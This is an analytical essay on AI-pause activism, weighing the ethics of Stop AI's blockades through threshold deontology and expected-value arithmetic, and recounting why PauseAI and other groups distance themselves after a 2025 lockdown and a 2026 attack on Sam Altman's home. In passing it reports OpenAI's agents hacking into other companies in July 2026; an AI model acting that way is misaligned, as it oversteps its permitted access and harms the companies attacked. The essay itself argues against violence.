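Researchers could learn a good deal more fairly easily by showing people real reports of Kaufmyn's arrest, a lawful march or neither, and then asking their views on an AI treaty and PauseAI. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding proposal for experiments on messages, puts the cost of recruiting about 1,600 participants at only $13,175. A survey of AI company employees would be harder to arrange but might be more useful, because a protest could influence employees who had to walk past it even if most voters forgot it.

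## Is nonviolent lawbreaking a small enough wrong for the stakes to justify it?

A short, peaceful blockade is a small enough wrong that fairly ordinary benefits could justify it, but only if it does more good than harm, and nobody knows whether the blockades of AI companies do. Multiplying a tiny cut in the risk of extinction by eight billion lives is a poor way to defend them, because the same calculation can make violence look defensible too.

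### Rules that give way

Consequentialists judge an act entirely by its results. Critics often reply with the case of a surgeon who has five dying patients, all in need of organs. In Thomson's version, from *The Realm of Rights* (1990), the surgeon asks a healthy young man to donate his organs, and he sympathises but refuses. Cutting him up would save four lives on balance, yet almost everyone agrees that the surgeon must not do it. A moral constraint protects him, which is a rule against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would bring about more good.

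Few people think every constraint holds regardless of the consequences. Thomson also imagines saving four lives by kicking somebody in the shin, leaving a bruise, and she thinks the kick is permissible. The gain is the same as in the surgeon's case, so the difference must lie in what happens to the victim. On her account, the worse an act makes things for the person it wrongs, the more good it has to do to be permissible.

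Threshold deontology extends this idea to grave wrongs. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander (2000) describes the version held by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who thinks it is wrong to kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but permissible, and perhaps required, once enough lives depend on it. Cook, in a thesis defending the theory, reports that Moore compares this to a dam, where the water can rise a long way before any spills over. Shelly Kagan calls people who hold this view moderate deontologists. Absolutists would refuse to torture an innocent person even to save a city.

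The threshold at which the stakes justify a wrong could be the same for every wrong, or it could rise with how serious the wrong is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on a sliding scale, it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. A sliding scale suits the blockaders better, because a single threshold high enough to rule out most torture would also rule out trespassing to prevent anything less than a catastrophe.

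### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Alexander thinks that deontologists add thresholds only to escape embarrassing examples, and that they can't explain why a threshold should be one number rather than another. Anthony Ellis had made a similar complaint in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992). He imagines terrorists who will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless you murder someone, then varies the number of people the murder would save from one to 400. Someone who rejects the murder when it saves one person and accepts it when it saves 400 seems to believe that it becomes right somewhere in between, but it is hard to see what could make it right at 27 and wrong at 26.

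Ellis argues that if murder is wrong in itself, whatever its results, then there is no common scale on which to weigh its wrongness against those results. Some deontologists reply that a wise person would judge each case on its merits. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because they don't say what the wise person should weigh or how.

Alexander's examples, which Cook tries to answer, show how strangely people might behave near a threshold. Suppose police may torture a terrorist's innocent mother to save 100 hostages, but not to save 99. They begin, and the terrorist reveals where one hostage is. Must they stop and let the other 99 die? Or suppose there are only 99 hostages, and the police lure a man in a wheelchair towards the bomb to bring the number to 100.

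Cook answers that the police need not stop, because the torture will save all 100 lives and that total justifies it. Luring the man is a further wrong that would need its own justification. Cook also replaces the single cutoff with a range. Between 50 and 100 lives, say, a person might be free either to kill or to refuse, and only above 100 would refusing be wrong. Cook would find the ends of the range by averaging people's considered judgements, which may differ between cultures. That would show where people draw the line without explaining why they are right to draw it there. Alexander has said he would want a deeper explanation even if nearly everyone settled on 56.

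*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) offers a more principled reply. On this account, the more stringent obligation always takes priority, and in a catastrophe the obligation to prevent the harm becomes the more stringent one, so the theory needs no extra rule to create a threshold. Critics will still want to know how to measure stringency. But the cases on either side of a boundary can differ even if the boundary is blurred, just as some men are clearly bald although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

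The charge of arbitrariness is also weaker against blockades than against murder. Ellis contrasts murder with speeding. A driver who speeds to get a heart attack patient to hospital can defend this fairly easily, because speed limits exist to protect life and the driver is trying to save one. People will disagree about particular cases, but they know what kinds of reasons are relevant. A blockade mostly delays and inconveniences people, and we weigh time and convenience against other goods every day, so it looks more like speeding than like murder.

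### Two ways to call a blockade a small wrong

A defender of the blockades might say that sitting in a doorway falls below any threshold. This could mean that a sit-in breaks no serious moral constraint, so it is permissible whenever it does slightly more good than harm. Or it could mean that a sit-in breaks only a weak constraint, so it is permissible when it does clearly more good than harm.

If no constraint applied, protesters could hold up 1,000 people for a minute each to gain somebody else 1,001 minutes, and owe nobody an apology. The people held up would find that hard to accept. If a weak constraint applies, protesters need a much better reason, and they may still owe something afterwards. Thomson thinks people should ask permission before infringing someone's claim and, if they can't get it, compensate for the harm later. Cook adds that even a justified breach is still somewhat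 wrong, so regret can be appropriate. Philosophers often use the example of a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone would blame the hiker, but most of us would expect the hiker to pay for the furniture.

The idea of a weak constraint fits the blockades better, because the companies and their staff both have a reasonable complaint. A company is entitled to decide who enters its premises. This right matters less than a householder's, since a company has no privacy to lose in its lobby and a few hours of trespass cost its shareholders almost nothing.

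Staff have a more important claim, to come and go freely, but even this can sometimes be overridden. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* cites quarantines, which confine people to stop an epidemic, and the compulsory purchase of land for a hospital. But officials impose quarantines under a law that voters can change, whereas blockaders act without such authority. The examples show that these rights have limits, but not that any citizen may decide when to override them.

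The claim not to be shut in or out is usually weak because it protects people only from a delay. Thomson's account implies that it can become much stronger. She imagines someone with a rare disease for whom a kick in the shin is fatal, and says that this person's claim not to be kicked is as strong as the claim not to be killed. The fire risk from a chained door likewise strengthens the claim not to be shut in, so protesters who lock a door need a stronger justification than those who sit beside an open one.

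Bystanders have claims too. In another of Thomson's examples, kicking a man would save five people from villains and only bruise him, but it would also knock his neighbour off a cliff, so the kick is wrong. Protesters who block a road similarly risk harming bystanders, such as a patient whose ambulance is delayed.

### Is breaking the law a further wrong?

Blockaders may also wrong their fellow citizens by breaking the law, whatever they do to the company. Philosophers use the term "political obligation" for the duty to obey the law because it is the law. They have argued about it at least since Plato described Socrates' refusal to escape from prison before his execution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), one of Socrates' arguments was, in effect, that escaping would take advantage of other Athenians, who had obeyed the laws he benefited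 from.

Modern philosophers have developed this into a theory of fair play. Stop AI's members benefit when other people obey the law and do not chain the doors to their meetings, so perhaps they owe others the same restraint. But nobody asked them whether they wanted to join this scheme. George Klosko replies that people can owe obedience for benefits they never asked for, if the benefits are important enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* raises the suspicion that the obligation then comes from the importance of the benefits and not from fairness.

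Rawls thought that most citizens of a reasonably just society have not voluntarily taken on a general obligation to obey its laws, but that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, which in practice usually requires obedience. A few sit-ins by people who then turn up for trial do little to weaken those institutions, but defying a judge's order is worse. Socrates also asked whether a city could survive if private individuals set aside the verdicts of its courts. That question applies much more to Reichstadter, who went back to OpenAI after a judge had told him to stay away, than to Kaufmyn, who served her sentence.

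John Simmons thinks that all these theories fail. His summary of the debate, *Obligation, political* (2019), describes sceptics as people who hold that most citizens, even of just states, have no political obligations. Most of these sceptics do not want to abolish the state. Michael Huemer is more radical and treats their position as second best, a possible step towards doing without government altogether.

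This scepticism helps the blockaders less than they might hope. Simmons denies that the law gives people an extra reason not to chain a door shut, but the staff inside still have a complaint that doesn't depend on the law. Stop AI also wants a law against building AGI, and on Simmons's view a researcher would have no duty to obey it merely because it was the law. Stop AI could reply that the researcher should obey it anyway because AGI is dangerous, but the people who most need a law to stop them don't believe AGI is dangerous.

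People who believe in a duty to obey the law usually think stronger reasons can outweigh it. So the duty, if there is one, makes a blockade somewhat harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

### A worked example

A simple rule captures most of this. An act of kind *a* is permissible only if its expected net good exceeds T(*a*), a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The expected net good is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability, minus the harm. Thomson counts chances in roughly this way. She is inclined to think that a kick that would very probably save a life is permissible even if the person dies anyway.

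The rule is worded "only if" because an act can pass this test and still be wrong, for instance when a harmless act would do the same good.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a blockade delays 500 employees by two hours each, or 1,000 hours in total. Suppose T for a blockade is 10,000 hours, so the good has to be about ten times the harm. Suppose also that saving a life gives someone another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, and that the blockade has a 10 per cent chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by one in a hundred million.

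If the protest succeeds, it saves on average 80 of the world's eight billion people. It has a 10 per cent chance of success, so the expected gain is eight lives, or 2.8 million hours. That is 280 times the threshold, so a benefit 250 times smaller would still just exceed it.

But a blockade can backfire, perhaps by alienating a legislator whose vote the campaign needed. The table shows how the answer changes with the chance of a backlash, assuming a backlash would raise the risk of extinction by as much as success would lower it.

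| Chance of helping | Chance of backlash | Expected lives saved | Net good in hours | Passes the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 8 | 2,799,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.08 | 27,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | −1,000 | No |
| 10% | 20% | −8 | −2,801,000 | No |

When a backlash is twice as likely as a benefit, the blockade leads to eight more deaths on average. Lowering the threshold would not justify it, because even a consequentialist who recognises no constraints would call it wrong. A change from 9.9 to 10 per cent is enough to reverse the answer, and research on protest is nowhere near that precise.

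High stakes therefore support the case for blockades less than they seem to, because they increase the harm of a counterproductive protest as much as the value of a helpful one. Someone who is fairly sure that blockades help will find the case for them overwhelming, and someone who is fairly sure that they backfire will find the case against them just as strong.

One could also object to adding up so many tiny benefits. Thomson points out that it is wrong to kill one person to spare billions of others a minor headache. She suggests that infringing someone's claim is justified only if at least one person gets a benefit large enough to justify it alone. In the example without a backlash, each person on Earth gets a one-in-a-billion better chance of survival, which is worth a little over a second of life and can't justify taking two hours from someone else.

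This rule seems too strict for small burdens. Airport security takes a few minutes from millions of travellers to make each flight very slightly safer, and most people accept it. Thomson knew that many readers would reject her suggestion and did not rely on it in her later arguments. Whether it makes sense to act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is a separate puzzle, often called Pascal's mugging.

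### Would the same reasoning justify violence?

The arithmetic also seems to justify too much. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves more than 1,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, a killing that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, so it would be permissible. A person who trusts their own forecast could meet almost any threshold this way.

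There is no good reason to think that violence would lower the risk. Other companies would carry on, and the one attacked would tighten its security, as OpenAI did in November 2025 in response to threats alone. The public would also have a reason to fear the people warning them about AI. With realistic numbers, the calculation weighs heavily against violence. Still, it is uncomfortable to object to murder only because it wouldn't work, and there are better objections.

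Killing violates a far graver constraint than trespass does. Thomson thinks that no number of lives can justify killing someone who has not agreed to it. She acknowledges that people get nervous about this when billions of lives are at stake. Perhaps a person ought to volunteer to die for the sake of billions, she says, but that doesn't permit anyone else to take that person's life by force. Similarly, people ought to give blood, but nobody may take it against their will. Absolutists go further and accept a saying Kant endorsed, "do justice though the world perish".

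Moore can't give this answer, because threshold deontologists believe that a large enough catastrophe overrides the constraint. They can set the threshold for killing very high, but if it is below eight billion lives, some sum would still pass it. They therefore have to rely more on the other objections.

One condition is that people must use the least harmful means. Thomson holds that nobody may infringe even a weak claim if they could do as much good without infringing any. People who fear AI can publish, march and lobby, and lawmakers have started to listen, so violence clearly fails this test. The blockades are also hard to justify under it, because police had offered to let the protesters at OpenAI use the pavement. That offer also weakens any necessity defence in court.

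Another objection is that people who believe the stakes are enormous are often bad judges of what to do about them. Thomson describes a father who thinks carefully about his baby's fever and concludes that he should starve the baby, who then dies. The father may not be to blame, but he still ought to have fed the baby. A protester who sincerely fears extinction can be just as mistaken. Also, if higher stakes justify more lawbreaking, whoever has the most extreme forecast would have the most freedom to break the law. If 100 frightened people consider the same desperate act and 99 decide against it, the one who goes ahead has probably misjudged it.

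If the protesters turn out to be wrong about AI, a sit-in does much less harm than a killing. Some employees lose a couple of hours, and the protesters can apologise and pay a fine, but nobody can make amends to a person they have killed. A disputed forecast can therefore make it reasonable to hold a sit-in, where the worst result is a late start to the working day, but not to do something that could kill someone.

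Violence would also destroy trust. Slowing AI down would require companies and governments to believe each other's promises, and campaigners need employees who are willing to talk to them. But Thomson warns against making trust the main objection to killing. She argues that cutting up the young man is wrong because of what the surgeon does to him, even if it would also make patients stop trusting their doctors. Likewise, an attack on an AI researcher would be wrong chiefly because of what it did to the researcher.

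Philosophers still disagree about whether it would be permissible to kill one innocent person if someone knew for certain that this was the only way to save everybody. Moore would allow it and Thomson would not. Nobody who worries about AI has that kind of certainty about the danger or the remedy.

Secret sabotage is a more realistic problem. Destroying a company's equipment is a less serious wrong than hurting someone, so in theory the stakes could justify it more easily. But the objections about lawful alternatives, bad judgement and trust still apply.

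### Can the blockades do without extinction?

Many people accept sit-ins over much smaller matters than the end of the world. The students who occupied the lobby below OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 were protesting the company's political influence, and people can judge whether that justified the sit-in without a forecast about superintelligence.

Stop AI could argue the same way. Suppose that, after OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies in July 2026, a blockade demanding stricter testing rules had a 1 per cent chance of getting them adopted, and that the rules would save ten lives. The expected gain is a tenth of a life, or 35,000 hours. Subtracting the 1,000 hours that the staff lose leaves 34,000, more than three times the threshold of 10,000. Like the earlier numbers, these are invented, but they are much closer to the kind of guess that people make about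 ordinary politics.

A great advantage of an argument based on modest stakes is that it can't justify anything terrible. Stakes of a tenth of a life are enough to excuse delaying people at a door but nowhere near enough to excuse hurting someone. The argument may also appeal to people who consider talk of extinction science fiction but would like AI companies to be more careful.

A blockade can affect the risk of extinction even if the protesters justify it on other grounds. If they are right about AI, a blockade that loses them an important ally is dangerous.

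The modest argument could justify sitting in a lobby for an afternoon to demand a safety rule, but hardly barricading OpenAI day after day until it closed, as Stop AI once hoped to do. Closing OpenAI would put thousands of employees out of work and take away a product that millions of people use. To justify that, the protesters would need to be right about extinction, and right that the barricades would help to prevent it.

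## Why do other pause groups keep their distance?

Other pause groups keep their distance from Stop AI mainly because they think breaking the law would lose them the trust of lawmakers, company employees and ordinary volunteers. PauseAI forbids it, while others stick to marches and meetings. The distance came to matter more after an alleged threat by a Stop AI co-founder in November 2025 and an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, although neither event shows that sit-ins lead to violence.

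### What each group allows

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group asks protesters to accept a code of conduct that requires them to remain nonviolent, obey the law, treat police officers and bystanders with respect, and report anyone who breaks the rules. They must also follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. That exception might cover refusing an improper order, but not blocking a door.

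PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, is stricter still. In a November 2025 statement, it said that its volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and follow the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site before a protest. They check signs and turn away any that could suggest violence, such as pictures of blood. They also assign a volunteer to make sure that nobody obstructs the pavement, whereas Stop AI's blockades are meant to obstruct.

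Stop the AI Race has a looser rule than PauseAI, which promises to obey the law. It invited people to "a peaceful, nonviolent march" on 21 March 2026, and used almost the same words for its next march that summer. A sit-in can also be peaceful and nonviolent. In practice the group has organised marches, not blockades.

Neither ControlAI nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appears to have published a rule on lawbreaking, so their positions can only be inferred from their actions. MIRI is a research organisation in Berkeley whose president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI long treated persuading the public as a distraction but has recently changed its approach, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Soares has toured to promote the book, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie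 Sanders at MIRI's offices.

ControlAI briefs politicians and also pays for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that got 1.8 million views. A blockade would do little for either organisation's current work, which may be part of why they avoid lawbreaking.

### The split over tactics

Before Stop AI existed, Sam Kirchner organised protests under the name "No AGI". On 12 February 2024 No AGI and PauseAI US held a lawful protest together outside OpenAI in San Francisco. PauseAI US says it did most of the organising and applied its usual rules.

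According to PauseAI US, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter then founded Stop AI because PauseAI US's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and blocking people's way out. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

The accounts agree that Stop AI's founders and PauseAI quarrelled over tactics, though the founders may never have formally been PauseAI organisers, since Kirchner already had his own group. Both sides wanted to halt the development of more powerful AI, and both rejected violence. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an essay by an organiser, said that Stop AI would refuse to work with any activist who planned anything other than a peaceful sit-in.

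### The marches of March and July 2026

The two San Francisco marches show what the lawful groups prefer. The first began with a rally outside Anthropic at noon on a Saturday. The organisers planned to walk to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with speeches at each office. They planned to finish with a celebration in Dolores Park at four o'clock. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

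Stop The AI Race told supporters to bring their families and dogs to the second march, which it postponed from 27 June to 11 July. No arrests are known from either march.

The narrow demand for a conditional pause seems to have attracted people who would have avoided a broader protest. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, said he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but admired the "elegance" of this demand. The same demand might have appealed to him just as much at a sit-in, but fewer people could have taken part without risking arrest.

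By the most demanding standard, these marches achieved about as much as the blockades, since no company promised to pause. But nobody went to jail over the marches, and no employee had to find another way into the building.

### The lockdown of November 2025

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. He wanted to talk about more than extinction because he thought very frightened people tend to shut down. Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, walked out of a planning meeting in November. He later came back and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall's side refused, Kirchner allegedly hit Hall several times in the head. Hall also said Kirchner had told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

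Stop AI said that when members met Kirchner later that day, he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. The group expelled him and told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety. On the morning of Friday 21 November, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty.

WIRED reported that shortly before 11 a.m. that day, San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. In a recording of police radio traffic, an officer or dispatcher named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people".

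OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. It circulated three photographs of the suspect and advised employees to remove their badges when they left and avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo. Later that day, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

The lockdown and the disappearance are well established. The evidence for the assault comes mainly from Hall and Stop AI, who had little reason to invent a story so damaging to their own group. The evidence for the murder threat and the weapons is much weaker. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that Kirchner had a weapon. As people passed on a warning about what he might do, they may have turned it into a report of what he had said he would do. The known warrant for his arrest is for missing a court hearing, and he is not known to have attacked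 anyone at an AI company.

Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" and warned the security teams of the major American AI companies. Warning its opponents was responsible and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group tolerated violence. But the group ended its statement by telling Kirchner that its members cared about him, then adding that it would never pause and would win. A commenter on a forum popular with AI safety advocates pointed out that this was an odd thing to write on a day when hundreds of people had feared for their safety.

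PauseAI US condemned threats of violence and stressed that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked activists to look for Kirchner and to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). OpenAI said nobody was hurt.

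Within 48 hours police also arrested two people over a shooting at the same house. They released the pair while the investigation continued, and Transformer reported that neither had any known connection to Moreno-Gama.

Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him.

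He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said that someone answered with a firm yes, and that he then stopped posting.

OpenAI said that society needed to work through the democratic process and that robust debate about AI was healthy, but that democracy had no place for violence against anyone. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, also condemned violence and intimidation. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke. She had to answer questions about a man she had never worked with instead of talking only about those events.

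### Would lawmakers stop listening?

PauseAI's most plainly stated reason is credibility. In its statement of values, it says that people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, so "we need to be extra careful to not look crazy". It advises members to mention how many of them have technical backgrounds. It also avoids party politics, and a movement known for arrests might find it harder to keep support from both left and right.

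The lawful groups can point to some results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that ControlAI's team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a PauseAI event where the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed how European rules might cover AI that companies use internally, and says several participants later met their own MEPs. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, began writing to politicians in early 2025 and concludes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that direct contact "actually works".

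This is good evidence that politicians will meet people who ask politely, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to meet them if another group were blocking doors. ControlAI won much of its support while Stop AI's members were being arrested and tried, though many of the politicians had probably never heard of Stop AI. The danger to PauseAI would be greater if the blockades became famous, because its name is easily confused with Stop AI's.

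Some people who fear AI think even lawful mass protest goes too far. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, acted on this worry when it parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which Sherman told a podcast audience that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the labs. Sherman later said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

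Protecting their credibility is a strong reason for pause groups to keep their distance from talk of arson. Sit-ins threaten it less clearly, because a legislator who has seen decades of them over other causes might not be shocked by another.

### Recruits, employees and legal risk

A lawful march is open to people who can't risk an arrest, including parents with small children and foreign researchers who might lose their visas. For its London march in February 2026, PauseAI promised an event that was "nonviolent, legal, and liaised with the police" so that families would feel welcome. About 300 people came. By the end of that November, police had arrested roughly a tenth as many people in all the sit-ins and blockades over AI.

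That comparison slightly overstates the march's advantage, because many people also come to watch and support a blockade. When protesters blocked Anthropic's doors on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 others demonstrated there lawfully, so the lawbreaking evidently did not keep everyone else away.

Company employees are probably more cautious. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal for people to join a Stop the AI Race march, tries to reassure staff at frontier AI companies that they would not be protesting against their employers, since the companies have hinted at supporting a pause. It says California law partly protects employees' political activity, but acknowledges that being photographed could still cause trouble at work. An employee who is nervous about marching past the office is unlikely to help blockade it. If employees are the most able to slow a company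 down, this may be the best practical reason for keeping some protests strictly lawful.

Legal liability gives an organisation another reason for caution, though the pause groups say little about it. An individual who blocks a door risks a fine or a short jail term. An organisation that plans the blockade might also face a lawsuit, and donors may not want their money spent on damages. PauseAI has funders and chapters in many countries, so it has more to lose from a lawsuit than a small group like Stop AI. But while liability can explain why PauseAI does not organise blockades, it doesn't explain why PauseAI would criticise other people for taking part in them.

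### Does lawbreaking lead to violence?

Kirchner went from lawful protests to blockades and then, according to Hall, gave up on nonviolence. His story seems to support the fear that protesters who break small laws will go on to break serious ones, but one person's history can't show that the blockades caused the change. Most people who joined the blockades didn't give up on nonviolence, and Wynd Kaufmyn served her sentence after she was convicted.

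The people closest to Kirchner blamed despair. Kaufmyn told Morgan that Kirchner seemed very depressed and increasingly frantic that AI might hurt his sister. If fear of extinction drove him, a rule against trespassing would not have removed that fear, because PauseAI also warns of extinction.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI pessimists, criticises both groups for this reason. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even without a call for violence. Techdirt likewise points to Stop AI's slogans, which include "AI Will Kill Us All". Weiss-Blatt's argument has some force, and Ellen's plea about 2027 suggests that people inside the movement share her concern. But people need to be able to say that something is deadly if it is. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned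 Goldman against confusing groups that want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks that ignoring their concerns can itself feed resentment.

The April attack is a poor argument for PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking. Moreno-Gama had spent two years on PauseAI's server, and he is not known to have joined a blockade. PauseAI was associated with him despite its strict rules.

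PauseAI and Stop AI both responded by arguing that organised protest makes violence less likely. PauseAI said that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, said that nonviolent organising was now more important "to give people something other than violence to do". The climate movement lends this argument some support, since decades of alarming warnings have not led to frequent attacks on oil executives. But an online forum may not be much of a community. Both groups told Moreno-Gama where they stood on violence, and neither seems to have had much other contact with him.

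PauseAI's case is moral as well as tactical. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls violence morally wrong and says that the group would reject personal attacks even if they helped. Stop AI could agree with all of that, so PauseAI needs a different argument to object in principle to a peaceful sit-in. The most likely one is Elmore's preference for "democratic change through democratic means". This familiar democratic objection counts more heavily against shutting a company down than against sitting in its lobby for an hour.

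### Do they act as if they believed it?

On 2 December 2026, the tenth day of Elliot Callender's hunger strike, Pho described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. People who want more disobedience often turn this into an accusation, asking whether advocates who really thought everyone they love might die within a few years would spend those years writing polite letters.

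Some supporters of civil disobedience want a much more confrontational movement. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says there is "no more time or use for appeasement", though it adds that its call to bring a sword is a metaphor. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* takes climate activists as a model, including Germany's Ende Gelände, whose members occupy coal mines. A Stop AI press release said that a small group could easily stop AGI. One of the group's organisers was less optimistic in 2024, and thought that a small group could make trouble for OpenAI and attract attention, but that many other communities would then have to join in to restrict AI.

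People can believe in a great danger without supporting every drastic response to it, contrary to what the accusers assume. A patient with a deadly cancer takes only the treatments likely to help. Research on protest has not settled whether blockades help, so a person can be terrified of AI and still sensibly prefer to write letters, which have not produced a pause either but rarely make enemies.

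Advocates also disagree about how great the danger is. The same essay on civil disobedience cites a 2021 survey of 44 researchers working on existential risk from AI. Their median estimate of that risk was 32.5 per cent, but individual answers ranged from 2 to 98 per cent. Someone near the bottom of that range has less reason to risk jail than someone near the top. Many lawful campaigners have also made sacrifices. PauseAI says its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers who gave up careers in the industry.

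Stop AI also fails a strict version of this test, since it blockaded OpenAI far less often than it had planned. Most people have jobs, families and limited courage, so their behaviour is a poor measure of what they believe about AI.

The charge is more convincing against people who reject disobedience because it would embarrass them. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Many of the people they supported found work in AI companies, universities and government. Someone whose friends work at Anthropic has personal reasons not to block its doors, and may easily mistake them for strategic ones.

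It also gives some reason to question PauseAI's flat ban, which would apply even if good evidence showed that sit-ins worked. The group could answer that a rule with exceptions would not reassure police or nervous volunteers, who want to know before a march what will happen at it. That is a sensible reason for one organisation to have a flat ban, but not for every organisation to have one.

### How far apart are they?

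The groups are less separate than their statements suggest. PauseAI US may not work with Stop AI, but its leader, Elmore, spoke at the San Francisco march in March 2026, which Stop AI members joined. Soares also gave a speech. One sign there read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which the people who check signs for PauseAI US might well have rejected.

PauseAI held its February march in London with a new group called Pull the Plug. Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion and one of the people in Britain most closely associated with civil disobedience, had announced that group's launch. PauseAI evidently cares more about whether an event is legal than about whether everyone connected with it always obeys the law.

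A few prominent researchers have dealt with both sides. Stuart Russell gave PauseAI an interview and testified for the defence at Kaufmyn's trial, though expert witnesses don't necessarily approve of what the defendant did. David Krueger went further, speaking at Stop AI's press conference on the morning of that trial and, according to KQED, at the rally outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026. Several people also fasted for a day to support Callender, whose protest was lawful but drastic enough to divide the movement.

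Stop AI has become more like its critics. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group's members did not want the message to be "all doom", and that people from Extinction Rebellion were helping them build a healthier organization. Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for the safety of everyone, including the employees of AI companies.

Some campaigners want the groups to stay separate but still want Stop AI to exist. Cathy Rogers, a consultant to Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement gained from having groups with different strategies and tactics. PauseAI could benefit in the same way if Stop AI drew attention to the danger and PauseAI offered politicians a calmer way to respond. But PauseAI would have to keep explaining how it differs from Stop AI, which Elmore found hard in April 2026.
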